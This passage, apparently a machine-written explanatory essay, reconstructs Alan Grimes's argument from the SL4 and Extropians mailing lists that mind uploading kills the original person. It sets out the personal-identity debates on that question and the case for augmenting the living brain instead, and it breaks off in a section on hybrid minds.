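# Alan Grimes's Case Against Mind Uploading and for Augmenting the Living Brain

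## Alan Grimes, the two mailing lists and the idea of uploading

Mind uploading is the idea of recording a brain's structure and activity in enough detail to run the same mind on a computer. Nobody has done it to a person. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to push human life and ability well past their present limits, have discussed it since the late 1980s, and much of the early argument took place on public email lists. Alan Grimes took part in two of them, SL4 and extropy-chat. The position associated with him is that uploading kills the person and leaves a copy behind, and that people who want more than an ordinary human mind should instead improve the living brain step by step.

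Eighteen searches across the two lists found no posts by Grimes, and the front page and author index of the SL4 archive would not open, so his own wording is unavailable for now. His posts may well survive in that archive, but without them this report lacks their dates and threads, and the names he used for himself and for the people he argued with. Any account of his case is therefore a reconstruction that has to borrow its reasoning from others who raised the same objections, some of them on the same lists. The uploading advocates, the list members who held that a person can survive being uploaded, are much easier to quote.

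### The two lists

The older list grew up around the magazine *Extropy*, whose title was coined as the opposite of "entropy". James Hughes's *The Politics of Transhumanism* traces it to Max O'Connor, a British student of philosophy and political economy at Oxford who became one of the pioneers in England of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later technology can revive them. O'Connor moved to the University of Southern California in 1988 for a doctorate, met another graduate student, T. O. Morrow, and founded the magazine with him. O'Connor later took the name Max More and became president of the Extropy Institute, which the Institute's *Support our future* describes as "a networking ideas exchange".

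The Extropians' email list dates from 1991 or 1992; More was unsure which when he wrote the post *Nextropians* in June 1999. In it he reassured a young subscriber, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had heard that the early archives were gone and had compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More had kept practically all of them. The list later continued under the name extropy-chat and was still active in February 2017, when Brent Allsop (2017), in *Theoretical Breakthrough?*, told members that a correspondent had given him the same argument about swapping out neurons what seemed like hundreds of times.

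SL4 was Yudkowsky's list. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale on which he had ranked ideas about the future by how strange they are. Uploading was at level three. The list was running by April 2001, when a subscriber to the Extropians' list posting as Arctic Fox (2001), in *Making HAL Your Pal*, pointed readers to SL4's archive for recent discussion of "seed AI", a program built to improve itself. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described SL4 as a moderated "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list, where advanced topics were usually preferred to going over the basics again. The main concern on the list was artificial intelligence. In *Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to another member at the end of 2004, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that what mattered was for someone to build a "Friendly AI" before someone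 else hacked together a self-improving one without that care.

This background is relevant to how Grimes was received. A member who argued on SL4 that uploading does not work was reopening a topic that the founder had ranked below the list's level. The Extropians' list was looser, and the question came up constantly there.

### Why members expected to be uploaded

Some of the reasons were part of being an Extropian. When the list changed servers in 1996, More (1996) reposted the group's creed, *The Extropian Principles*, for newer subscribers. It defines extropy as a measure of intelligence, energy, vitality, opportunity and growth, among other things, and Extropianism as the philosophy that seeks to increase it. An aging body and a skull of fixed size hinder that pursuit. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew the group and did not much like its politics, wrote in *The Extropian Creed*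 that its members wanted to advance every technology as fast as possible and eventually leave humanity behind.

Avoiding death was the more personal motive. Cryonics preserves a frozen brain but offers no obvious way to restart it. Uploading fills that gap because a computer model requires the information in the tissue, but not living tissue. In the subtitle of *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010), the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth calls brain preservation followed by uploading "a cure for death". A third motive was keeping up with machines. If they come to think faster than people do, the philosopher David Chalmers writes in *Mind Uploading* (2014), people who want to match them will probably have to dispense with their "biological core entirely".

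Not everyone pictured a comfortable uploaded future. In *If Uploads Come First*, published in *Extropy*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if uploading arrived before human-level AI. He started from the fact that uploads can be copied quickly and cheaply. Uploads that valued life even when it was hard or short would multiply and wages would fall, though total wealth should rise. Copying was therefore part of the idea of uploading from the start, and critics were not the only people who discussed it.

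By 2004, a member of SL4 could mention expecting to upload and draw almost no comment. In a thread on *The Future of Human Evolution*, one member described a change he might make to his own mind as "among the first things I'd do after uploading". Michael Wilson (2004) scolded him at some length for his readiness to tinker with a mind he did not understand, but did not challenge the uploading. Wilson distinguished changes to a mind's goals or its way of reasoning from "a simple substrate change", which leaves its decisions as they were. The substrate is the material a mind runs on, such as nerve tissue or computer hardware, so on this way of thinking uploading is harmless. However his argument is reconstructed, Grimes disputes that a change of substrate is simple.

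### From scan to running mind

Chalmers distinguishes three routes, and they differ mostly in what becomes of the original brain.

Destructive uploading is the method closest to existing laboratory practice. Technicians preserve the brain, for instance by freezing it, and cut it into very thin layers, which destroys it. They scan each layer to record where the neurons lie, which ones connect, and as much as they can about the strength and type of every connection. They then use the scan to build a software model that represents each recorded neuron and calculates how it would respond to incoming signals. Hanson's version depends heavily on this step, because it assumes only that people learn to model "small brain units". Nobody has to understand memory or personality as such, since if the units behave correctly and the wiring is right, the behaviour of the whole should follow. Finally, the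 technicians start the model and connect it to a body or a simulated world. If all has gone well, something wakes up that remembers being the patient.

Nondestructive uploading differs from the destructive kind only in its first step, the scan, which has to read the living brain without harming it. Chalmers imagines a form of functional brain imaging precise enough to capture the activity of single neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons), but concedes that no such technology is expected soon. Nondestructive uploading has been the more useful thought experiment because the original and the copy both exist afterwards and can be questioned. In a May 2001 post to *Uploading and the survival hang-up*, Emlyn imagined being told, while still on Earth, that the scan had gone perfectly and that the copy was having a great time driving sensor pods around the asteroid belt. Emlyn would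 have been happy to meet the copy, but less so if it had emptied Emlyn's bank account.

The third route, gradual replacement, swaps a working brain's parts for artificial ones a few at a time until none of the original remains. In Chalmers's version, a tiny machine attaches itself to one neuron, learns to reproduce its behaviour, takes over its job, and moves on to the next. John Filiss recounts an older version, published by the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988, in *Pattern Identity*. In it, a robot surgeon opens the skull, rests its hand on the surface of the brain, and works inwards, replacing tissue with simulation while the patient stays awake. Gradual replacement also destroys the brain, but it does so slowly and with a functioning mind present at every stage, which is why people who would refuse the slicing machine sometimes accept the surgeon. Christofer Bullsmith, a sceptic posting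 to the Extropians in June 2002, suggested making uploading so long-winded that it became "more like offloading", to secure a causal continuity of the self. He expected his readers to think this a waste of time and money.

The three routes overlap somewhat in practice. Dan Fabulich (2000), in *Can I kill a Copy?*, pointed out that if an upload runs on anything like a present-day computer, the machine will constantly copy it while caching data, moving it and writing it to disk. Someone who accepts the first transfer but rejects all later copying would need to explain why the two differ.

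### How far brain emulation has come

Brain emulation, the technical project behind uploading, has reached the fruit fly. In 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published a wiring diagram in *Nature* of the whole brain of one adult female fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In the same year Philip Shiu and colleagues turned that map into a running simulation of more than 125,000 neurons, and used it to predict which cells respond when a fly tastes sugar and which drive feeding. Experiments on live flies confirmed most of the predictions tested. In mammals, researchers have mapped only pieces of the brain. The MICrONS consortium's 2025 map covers about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with some 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

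The fly work is a long way from uploading a fly. The map came from a dead animal cut into thousands of slices, so the method is destructive. The simulation also uses the same simple firing rule for every neuron and leaves out learning and hormones. It behaves in some respects like a fly's brain, but nobody has shown that it preserves anything specific to the fly that was mapped. Some people on the lists' successors still expect rapid progress. In *Brain uploading by October 2028?*, John Clark (2025) passed on a forecast that, because of AI, uploading would no longer be science fiction by that date. He thought the forecasters might be wrong by many months but not by many years.

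### One person or two exactly alike

None of this engineering settles the question that divided the lists, which depends on two meanings of the word "same". Two cars from one production line can be the same in the sense that they are exactly alike, but they are still two cars, and scratching one leaves the other unmarked. If the owner of one has it resprayed from red to blue, it looks different but is still the same car she bought. Philosophers call this second kind of sameness numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing.

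A perfect upload is, by definition, exactly like the original in every mental respect, at least for a moment. Whether it is numerically the same person is a further question, and the one that matters to someone deciding whether to be scanned. Chalmers rightly separates this from the question of whether an upload would be conscious at all, since a critic can grant that the upload has a rich inner life and still deny that it is the patient's life. An Extropian took roughly this position in a June 2002 post titled *Uploading -- not quite what you want it to be?*. The poster argued that a copy, once active, diverges and becomes a different person, as twins do despite their shared DNA, and preferred to think of copies as offspring.

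The disagreement stems from two accounts of what it takes for a person to survive. On the pattern view, a person survives wherever the right mental organisation continues, whatever it runs on. Hayworth holds a version of this view. He thinks the self is the pattern of the brain's circuitry, so a faithful upload is a way of staying alive.

On the physical continuity view, a person survives only if the same brain, or enough of it, continues to exist. On this view, an upload made from a sliced brain is a new person with a dead person's memories.

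Grimes's negative claim depends on something like the second view, which many others shared. In The New Atlantis, the physicist Mark Gubrud recalls debating the point with transhumanists for years before taking a paper against uploading to one of their conferences in 2003. Subscribers to the Extropians' list were already tired of the debate by the spring of 2001. One member complained that the topic was so dead it no longer even smelled. Replying in May 2001, Harvey Newstrom agreed with that member that a copy was obviously not an acceptable way to upload, but said many other subscribers found the opposite answer just as obvious. He called it a frequently asked question, "but we do not have consensus on the answer".

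## Why Grimes says uploading kills the original

The argument that uploading kills the original is easiest to follow if the scan is harmless at first. A machine scans the whole brain of a woman called Ruth without damaging it, and an hour later a computer starts to run the result. Ruth gets up from the scanner. The upload remembers lying down in it too and believes that it is Ruth, but if somebody pricks Ruth's finger, the upload feels nothing. If the machine had instead destroyed Ruth's brain while scanning it, the computer would have received the same data and the upload would have woken with the same beliefs. A critic will ask how Ruth's death could have made the upload into Ruth.

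Reconstructed in steps, the argument associated with Grimes runs like this:

1. After a nondestructive scan there are two individuals, and the upload is not the original.
2. A destructive scan gives rise to the upload in the same way, from the same information.
3. Whether the upload is the original cannot depend on whether somebody else happens to be alive.
4. So after a destructive scan the upload is still not the original.
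5. Nothing else remains that could be the original.
6. So the original is dead.

All six steps concern identity. Critics of uploading usually add a claim about continuity, that a person lasts only as long as the same brain or its mental process continues. Many also add a claim about substrate, that a computer is the wrong sort of thing for a person to be. Refuting one of these claims may not refute the others, though they are easy to confuse. The list members quoted here were answering one another, not Grimes.

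### Two survivors

Eugene Leitl, a regular on the Extropians' list, found it disconcerting in May 2001 that the members could not settle the copy question, because he thought it could be "formally stated". Part of it can be, with B as the woman who lay down, R as the woman who got up, and U as the upload. If R and U were both B, they would be the same individual. But R is eating lunch and U is not, so they are two individuals, and at most one of them can be B.

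Heartland (2010) built a position on this point in *2010 check-up*, a thread in an online group about personal identity. Heartland argued that two objects are two, however alike they are, because otherwise they would be a single object. Heartland considered this as settled as one plus one making two, and said the rest of the position was extrapolated from it.

The logic is sound, but it does not establish the first premise. It shows only that the two survivors cannot both be Ruth. To conclude that the woman on the table is Ruth, the critic needs a further reason, and the obvious one is that she has Ruth's brain. So step one already relies on the claim about continuity, though the critic seems only to be counting. Someone who holds the pattern view has no such reason to choose between the survivors, and may say that they have an equal claim to be Ruth, or that strictly speaking neither is.

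Some Extropians looked for a reason that did not mention the brain. In June 2001 one subscriber summed up the case against treating the copy as the original by saying that the two had diverged, so some measurement could distinguish them. The subscriber was answering Lee Corbin, who had objected that such reasons depend on what "I" means and fail if the concept is made somewhat broader. A simpler objection is that a measurement could also distinguish Ruth at lunch from Ruth at breakfast, and nobody thinks she died in between.

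The argument from divergence is an odd one for a sceptic to use. If divergence is what makes the copy someone else, then killing Ruth during the scan removes the difficulty, because she has no later experiences that the upload lacks. One Extropian who relied on the argument in June 2002 concluded that a copy would have to stay in stasis or synchronised with the original, and that uploading was no route to immortality.

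Ruth's wishes seem to be better evidence. In the 2001 thread on the "survival hang-up", the member who complained that the topic was dead also said that after a fork one would have to ask both individuals whether they minded being terminated. The member expected to mind very much, as most people would. An uploading advocate can answer that Ruth would lose only an hour of memories, about as much as she would lose under a strong sedative. But a sedated patient wakes up, and it is hard to imagine Ruth accepting the comparison with a gun pointed at her.

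### Whether killing the original could help

The third premise most needs a defence, even though it sounds obvious. In the June 2002 thread *Uploading -- not quite what you want it to be?*, a sceptic tried to explain why other members did not find it compelling. The sceptic suggested that when the scan destroys the body, people settle on the emulation as the "best candidate survivor", much as an obituary lists the relatives who survive the deceased.

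The sceptic offered this as an explanation of a mistake, but some philosophers have defended it as true. Under Robert Nozick's 1981 "closest continuer" theory, a later thing is the same as an earlier one if it continues the earlier thing closely enough and nothing else continues it better. Nozick's example was the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove out of Austria. If three members reach Istanbul and keep meeting, they can reasonably call themselves the Circle. But if it turns out that a larger group of members has been meeting in America all along, the three in Istanbul are only an offshoot, even though nothing about their own meetings has changed.

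If people are like that, the third premise is false. The upload is Ruth if she has died and somebody else if she has not, so its identity depends on events in another room. If the machine meant to destroy Ruth's brain jams, the upload is not Ruth, although it knows nothing about the jam and would have been Ruth if the machine had worked. This seems tolerable for a discussion circle, since not much depends on which group keeps the name. It is harder to accept for a person who wants to know whether she will wake up, so the third premise remains plausible. But the premise is a judgement about what sort of thing a person is, and someone can reject it without making a logical error.

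Those who accept the premise tend to describe destructive uploading bluntly. Bullsmith called it committing suicide for the chance of spawning some simulations of one's higher functions, and said he would rather live forever and improve himself. Stolyarov (2013), a transhumanist, also rejected it. He wrote in *Transhumanism and Mind Uploading Are Not the Same* that uploading a mind and then killing the body was about the most counterproductive thing a person could do "short of old-fashioned suicide". He added that no serious transhumanist thinker he knew of endorsed the procedure, though three years earlier Hayworth had published a defence of preserving brains and then uploading them.

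### The brain's changing matter

The standard reply from advocates of uploading to the claim about continuity is that the brain is always replacing its matter. Most neurons in the human cortex are as old as the person, but they replace nearly all of their proteins within weeks or months. If people survive that, advocates argue, then the particular matter is not what keeps them the same. Moravec used this point in 1988 to support what he called pattern identity, the view that a person's essence is the pattern and process in the head and body, and that the machinery underneath is dispensable.

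Stathis Papaioannou put a version of this to Heartland, who believed that people survive a change of atoms but do not survive being copied. Papaioannou asked how Heartland would answer someone who thought that new matter meant a new person, even when the change was gradual. Heartland replied that a mind is a process rather than matter, an exchange of energy between neurons and synapses at a particular place and time. Heartland said the mind relates to its atoms roughly as a web browser relates to network cables, which can be replaced without changing the browser.

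Papaioannou then turned Heartland's reasoning around, arguing that the process might continue even though the first mind has died and the new one has only its memories and the delusion of having lasted. Heartland replied that this made no sense because the process *is* the mind, and compared it to saying of a ball that the object exists but the ball does not. Papaioannou answered that if Heartland could say an interruption kills even though it looks and feels like survival, someone else could say the same of new atoms, and asked why anyone should accept one definition and refuse the other.

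This is a good question, and Heartland's answer is close to a restatement. But the exchange supports uploading less than Papaioannou wanted. It shows that a critic should not base the case on keeping particular atoms. A critic can drop that requirement and still point out that a living brain changes its molecules while remaining one working organ, as a ship can stay in service while the crew replaces its planks. Building a second ship from the plans is a different operation. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, reject the preference for gradual methods that often accompanies this distinction.

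A related reply appeals to changes of character. In *Liberating Minds from Brains*, Goertzel asks in what sense he is the same "me" as when he was five, and whether the mathematician John Nash was the same man after he became schizophrenic. He quotes the transhumanist Sasha Chislenko, who thought that ordinary lives contain many transitions that "hardly preserve our identity" on any reasonable definition. The observation is fair, but it raises a problem for the pattern view. A five-year-old and the adult she becomes share rather little mental organisation. If they are still one person, something other than a close match of pattern must make them so, and the continuing brain is an obvious candidate.

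### Sleep, anaesthesia and the stopped brain

Advocates of uploading often point out that if an interruption killed a person, sleep would seem dangerous too, yet nobody is afraid of a nap. Heartland answered that the mental process continues during sleep but ends when the brain freezes. The claim about sleep is physiologically correct. The brain stays active during sleep and, to a lesser degree, under an ordinary anaesthetic, even though consciousness is lost for a while.

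In some operations, surgeons cool a patient to about 18°C and stop the circulation for about half an hour, during which the brain's electrical activity stops. Hayworth's defence of uploading centres on this kind of case. His essay opens with a patient who has an aneurysm deep in the brain that is about to burst. The patient's doctor offers an untested procedure that may give the surgeons enough time to clip it. Patients do survive surgery that halts brain activity. They wake up with their memories and go home, and their families don't think of them as having died.

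Anyone who thinks that a person *is* an unbroken mental process must conclude that these patients died on the operating table and that someone else went home. Heartland was uneasy about such conclusions. By 2010, Heartland was willing to reconsider only whether a life could resume after all mental activity had stopped. Heartland admitted to disliking the view and looking for a loophole in it, but had not found one.

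A critic of uploading can respond by tying survival to the physical brain rather than to its continuous activity. The patient's brain was cold and silent during the operation, but it stayed intact in the skull. On this version of the physical continuity view, which is the one Grimes's position most needs, the patient survives surgery but would not survive having the brain sliced and modelled on a computer. Hayworth's case therefore defeats only the claim that brain activity must never stop. To defend uploading, he must also claim that the brain's structure would preserve the person outside the brain, and the operation cannot test that because the structure never left.

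### Whether survival requires identity

Papaioannou conceded that the upload is not Ruth but denied that this matters much. Papaioannou argued that identity is partly a question of what words people apply to the facts, as when they argue about whether a car is the same car after a new engine, and cited as evidence that the two of them agreed on every fact and still disagreed about survival. For Papaioannou, feeling as if one has survived is good enough, and such an "illusory survival" is "just as good as the real thing".

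Heartland answered that a thing can look and quack like a duck and turn out to be a toy with a tape player inside. A copy's feeling that it is alive and has your memories doesn't show whether you survived. Heartland has the stronger argument here, because the upload will feel like Ruth whether or not she has survived.

Derek Parfit, a philosopher at Oxford, gave a much stronger argument for the same conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his thought experiment, surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant each half into a new body. Either half can support his whole mental life, so if only one transplant worked, he would survive. But both work, and two people wake up with his memories and character. He cannot be identical with both, and there is no reason to choose one over the other, so by the ordinary logic of identity he is neither. Yet his relation to each is just what it would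 have been if the other transplant had failed, so it is hard to see how a double success could be as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is not identity but the continuity of memories, intentions and character, and on his view any reliable cause of that continuity is enough.

In Ruth's case, this leaves the six steps intact up to and including the claim that the upload is not her, but it removes most of the reason to fear the result. She should regard a destructive scan as about as good as ordinary survival.

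A critic could agree with Parfit that identity is not what matters, but hold that what matters is the continued life of enough of one's brain. This critic would accept the transplants in the divided-brain case, since each of the two people has half of the original brain, but would refuse the scan. To rule out this position, Parfit needs his separate claim that the cause of mental continuity is unimportant, which the divided-brain case does not establish.

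### Patterns and souls

The critics in turn complain that the pattern view brings back the soul. Gubrud writes in his 2003 paper, and repeats in The New Atlantis, that nobody can state an argument for the transfer of identity "without invoking nonphysical entities". He finds dualism in Moravec's language and in everyday phrases such as "my brain" and "my body", which suggest an owner distinct from both. He also cites Patrick Hopkins, who was due to tell a transhumanist conference that uploading will not preserve personal identity, and that its defenders profess materialism while treating the mind as the functional equivalent of a soul.

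The complaint is fair against anyone who speaks of a mind moving from the brain to the machine, since only information moves. But the pattern view doesn't require the mind to move. *Psychological continuity, spectrum arguments, & the possibility of uploading*, a set of lecture slides, explains the older idea behind this view, which comes from John Locke. While a materialist says that a child, an adult and an old woman are one person because they are the same material thing, Locke says they are one person because psychological connections link them. These connections don't require a soul, just as a novel doesn't need one to survive the burning of its manuscript when a printed copy exists.

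The comparison with a novel has a different problem. A novel exists wherever there is a copy, so if Ruth is a pattern in that sense, she is both on the table and in the computer, and both hungry and not hungry. Ruth also thinks and eats, which particular things do and novels do not, so she seems to be a particular thing. Some philosophers hold that she is a living organism, in which case no transfer of data could put her into a computer. An advocate can instead say that a person is a particular thing that lasts as long as the right pattern continues, but that raises the question of the two survivors again.

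Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who later co-wrote a technical roadmap for brain emulation, told the Extropians he expected the argument to continue. Some people identify a person with a pattern and others with a body, and he thought neither side could persuade the other. He was a little too pessimistic. The case of the stopped brain gives someone who identifies a person with an unbroken process a reason to reconsider, and the case of the two survivors is a problem for anyone who says a person is simply a pattern.

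### The claim about substrate

The copy argument does not depend on the claim that computers are the wrong material. If technicians used Ruth's scan to grow a second brain from ordinary nerve tissue, there would still be two women, and the six steps would still apply. The claim about material does not depend on the copy argument either. If software cannot be conscious, an upload is not Ruth or anyone else, whether or not the copy argument succeeds.

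Heartland came close to such a claim by saying that "bits can't live". On this view, a mind needs matter, space, time and energy in a particular configuration, and a recorded brain pattern is only a flat projection of it. This is a good objection to the idea that Ruth could be a file on a disk. It has less force against a running upload, which also occupies hardware, uses energy and takes time. Papaioannou said that the process can run again given the pattern and suitable hardware. Wilson's phrase "simple substrate change" doesn't establish that Ruth would survive, however, since a perfect copy could make all of her decisions without being her.

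Professional philosophers lean towards the critics. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget ran with Chalmers, about 54% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that "mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation)" is death, and about 27% towards the view that it is survival. The split was much closer for a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller out of new matter, with about 40% for death and 35% for survival. Both procedures make a copy, but only uploading replaces the brain with a computer, so the difference suggests that some philosophers object more to the computer than to the copying, perhaps because they doubt that the emulation would be conscious. The uploading question does not specify whether the replacement happens all at once or neuron by neuron.

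## Augmenting the living brain instead

Instead of uploading, the position associated with Grimes proposes augmentation, which means adding devices or biological improvements to a living brain that keeps working. Augmentation doesn't create a second copy of the person, so the question of which one is the original does not come up, at least at first.

Bullsmith felt "a much more personal interest" in enhancements, whether medicinal, biological, mineral or computational, than in uploading. Stolyarov also treats augmentation as a separate route to a longer life, alongside periodic repair of the body, and attributes the augmentation route to the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

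### From repair to enhancement

The programme, as pieced together from posts like these, starts with medicine that keeps the brain healthy. Devices then restore abilities that patients have lost, and later versions give healthy people abilities they never had. Forste (1996), in *soft incremental uploads*, gave an economic reason for this order. Chips trained to mimic very small pieces of brain tissue might treat aphasia, the loss of language that can follow a stroke. Health care would pay for the research, and engineers could then use the same methods on healthy people.

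Leitl, whom Forste was answering, thought "soft incremental uploads" were a myth. According to a reply in the same thread, part of the difficulty was that flat silicon chips could replace too few neurons and had too few physical connections. Useful implants would need three-dimensional molecular circuitry and active cooling, which did not yet exist.

Implants have since restored some lost functions, but they have not clearly augmented healthy people. Nicholas Card and colleagues reported in 2024 that a man with motor neurone disease could produce text by trying to speak, at about 32 words a minute and with 97.5% accuracy, using 256 electrodes in his brain. LIMSWiki's *Brain implant* cites a 2023 report on four patients who operated a computer through an implant and had no serious adverse events in the first year. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said in September 2025 that 12 people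 had received its device. These are large gains for someone who cannot speak or move, but a healthy person would gain nothing from the speech implant Card described, because ordinary speech runs at about 150 words a minute.

A more ambitious proposal, *how humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, describes an implant that works as an accessory cortex. It would start nearly blank, with enough structure to sort different kinds of information, and the person's experiences would fill it. Upgrades would enlarge it until it supplied most of the person's consciousness.

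The reason to think the person survives the early stages is that her brain is still there and working, and a device that helps it no more ends her life than a hearing aid does. She can also try one change at a time and switch off a device she dislikes. That advantage is smaller than it seems, because an implant that alters her judgement also alters how she judges the implant. Wilson's warning on SL4 about tinkering with a mind one does not understand applies here too, and a living brain has no backup to restore if the tinkering goes wrong.

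### What uploading would leave behind

Some members preferred augmentation for reasons unrelated to survival. In July 2001 Chris Hibbert rejected uploading in remarks to the Extropians. Hibbert wanted a better mind but also wanted to climb "the real rocks", with real erosion and unpredictable weather. Brian Atkins replied that people who talk this way imagine a cheesy simulation, but a good one could be just as real as the real world.

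Atkins did not fully answer the objection, since Hibbert could agree that a simulated mountain feels perfect and still want the real one. A better reply is that an upload could control a robot body and climb the real mountain, much as Emlyn's imaginary copy drove sensor pods around the asteroid belt. Hibbert objects to living in a simulation, which uploading does not require.

Bullsmith also objected that memory uses the muscles, and could recall a certain phone number only with a right hand and a keypad. Robert Bradbury, replying in June 2002, expected an upload to need to adapt somewhat, as the brain does to a cochlear implant, which feeds sound signals to the auditory nerve. This seems right. Having to relearn a phone number is an inconvenience, and a critic who thinks the upload has suffered something worse must return to the claim that it is not the original person.

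### Speed, tissue and backups

Uploading advocates have a stronger case when they point to the limits of augmentation. Chalmers argues that people who want to match machines will probably have to give up the biological core because of its limited speed and capacity. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while processors run at billions of cycles a second.

This limit still partly applies to a hybrid mind. Suppose Ruth's artificial parts take no time to do their work, but her neurons must still do 1% of the work in any train of thought at the old speed. She can then think at most 100 times faster than before. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the general point about computers in 1967: if a fraction *t* of a task stays at the old speed, the whole task cannot speed up by more than a factor of 1/*t*. For a thousandfold gain, Ruth could leave no more than 0.1% of the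 work to her neurons. Anyone who augments to keep pace with machines therefore has a reason to give the brain less and less to do. A critic can choose not to keep pace and accept a hundredfold gain.

The tissue is also hard to extend. James Rogers told the Extropians in November 1996 that replacing individual components was completely feasible because the brain tolerates faults. He thought enlarging an architecture not designed to grow would be much harder. Another member pointed out that the brain grows a great deal between the womb and the teenage years, but that growth follows a developmental plan and doesn't show that an adult brain could take on a large artificial region. Rogers also worried that the interface would have to interpret millions or billions of simultaneous signals in both directions. Bradbury added the problem of heat. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, and hardware inside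 the skull must not produce more heat than the tissue can carry away. He favoured a network of optical fibres through the brain, with a data port to machines outside.

Backups are another difficulty for augmentation, because an augmented brain stays in one skull. Bradbury argued that even an uploaded mind can die from what he called local hazards, and that the remedy is to spread it over large distances. He thought that a widely distributed mind could expect to live for trillions of years. By comparison, if medicine abolished ageing but left a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal accident each year, a person would have about a 37% chance of reaching a thousand.

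Whether backups are an advantage depends on which view of identity is right, though. In December 2000 Emlyn and Newstrom agreed that a backup would be very grateful to be run, but that running it would not help the original at all. Newstrom described backups as replacement copies. On the pattern view, Ruth gives up a great deal of safety by keeping her living brain, while on the physical continuity view, backups would never have protected her.

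Someone unsure whether uploading kills the person has a reason to augment first. Waiting means giving up some speed and safety if uploading is harmless, but it avoids death if it is not. This reasoning suits the young and healthy. A dying patient who waits may lose the brain anyway, and a frozen brain cannot be augmented until someone revives it.

In a July 1999 thread, *longevity vs singularity*, one member of the Extropians' list gave a different reason for working on the gradual route. The member wrote that uploading deserved extra effort because it was presumably harder to achieve than conscious AI, and that people should strongly discourage attempts to build conscious machines. The member used "uploading technology" to mean the whole range of neural interfaces and enhancements that could make brains "more efficient and less organic", which makes augmentation an early part of uploading.

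### Moravec's operation

Moravec's robot surgeon makes that usage hard to resist, because each stage of the operation looks like fitting one more implant. The surgeon numbs only the patient's skull, chooses a clump of about a hundred neurons near the brain's surface, measures its structure and chemistry without damaging it, and writes a program that models it. The program runs on a computer beside the table and receives the same signals as the clump, so the surgeon and the patient can check that the two respond alike.

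The surgeon then places tiny relays between the clump and the surrounding brain, and gives the patient a button. While she holds it down, the simulation drives the neighbouring tissue in place of the clump. When she lets go, the clump takes over again. Once she is satisfied that there is no difference, the surgeon makes the new connection permanent, removes the clump and starts on the next. Occasionally the surgeon merges several simulations into one more efficient program. In the end the skull is empty, the whole mind is running on the computer, and the surgeon disconnects the old body.

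The button provides only weak evidence that the patient has lost nothing. If the simulation sends exactly the signals that the clump would have sent, the rest of the brain will behave exactly as before, including the parts that produce the words "I notice no difference", so the patient would say this whether or not she had lost something. A 1996 exchange on a "wet uploading organism" relied on the same kind of evidence. One member imagined an engineered organism that destroys neurons, fills the gaps and redirects their connections to a virtual brain. Someone replied that progressive replacement would feel like no change, unlike being copied.

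Newstrom preferred gradual replacement because there is only one person at a time and nobody gets terminated along the way. Emlyn compared it to an axe that has had three new heads and seven new handles and is still the family axe. But in the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes raised a problem about a ship that also applies to the axe. Suppose someone keeps every old plank as the crew replaces it, and later puts the planks back together in the same order. There are now two ships, one made entirely of the original wood, and the question is which of them is the original ship.

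If Moravec's surgeon kept each clump of Ruth's neurons alive and wired them all together again in a second skull, a woman with Ruth's own neurons would wake up. On the physical continuity view, she would have at least as good a claim to be Ruth as the computer has. The operation therefore avoids the duplicate that worried Newstrom only because the surgeon discards the neurons that could form one. Destructive scanning avoids it in the same way.

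Grimes's position, as reconstructed, does not settle whether he would accept the operation, because "the same brain" could mean an organ that can change its parts or a piece of living tissue. If it means living tissue, the patient is dead by the time the last of it is gone. If it means an organ, she might survive a version in which artificial neurons replace her own one by one inside the skull, as in Chalmers's account. Even then, Moravec's version is harder to accept, because it ends with an empty skull and a program on a nearby computer, as a destructive scan does. Gubrud, retelling the operation in The New Atlantis, asks what would be different if all the cells died at once.

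### Ten years or an hour

One possible answer to Gubrud is that the patient needs time. A surgeon who took ten years to replace all 86 billion neurons would have to replace about 270 a second without a break. The patient could not test them all, because even in clumps of a hundred neurons, spending one second with the button on each of the 860 million clumps would take 27 years. Still, less than 0.03% of the brain would change on any one day. Doing the whole job in an hour would mean replacing 24 million neurons a second.

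It is hard to see what the extra time would do. If every artificial neuron behaves exactly like the one it replaces, the rest of the brain has nothing to adapt to, so the schedule makes no difference to how the brain works. If the replacements are imperfect, a slow schedule lets the brain adapt to them, which is a good medical reason to go slowly. But this adaptation only keeps the patient functioning. It doesn't settle whether she is still Ruth, which is what the critics asked about a perfectly functioning upload.

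Ten years is also slow compared with the brain's own turnover of proteins. A critic can point out that the brain does that rebuilding itself, from food, and that the result is more living brain tissue. But these are differences in the material and the method of replacement, so stretching the surgery to a century would not reduce them.

Chalmers gives a version in which a surgeon replaces 1% of a brain each month for a hundred months. It seems wrong to say that the patient dies in any particular month, and if she survives each month, she survives them all. This reasoning has the same form as the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which no single grain makes the difference between a heap and no heap, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. A critic may say that the patient likewise fades out with no precise moment of death, and that replacing her brain more slowly would not save her.

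Wiley and Koene conclude that gradual replacement is no better than scanning and copying. They mean this to reassure people about the scan, but a reader who already believes the scan is fatal can agree that the two methods are equivalent and refuse both.

The order of replacement may matter more than the pace. About four fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. A few people born without one have lived to adulthood, with impaired movement and speech. The surgeon could spend the first eight years replacing neurons in the cerebellum and change very little of what Ruth's friends would recognise as Ruth.

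### When machines do 99% of the thinking

In this hypothetical case, Ruth keeps all her neurons. She gets her first implant at 30 and keeps adding to it, and by 80 the artificial parts do 99% of her thinking. When her brain dies, those parts keep running without interruption.

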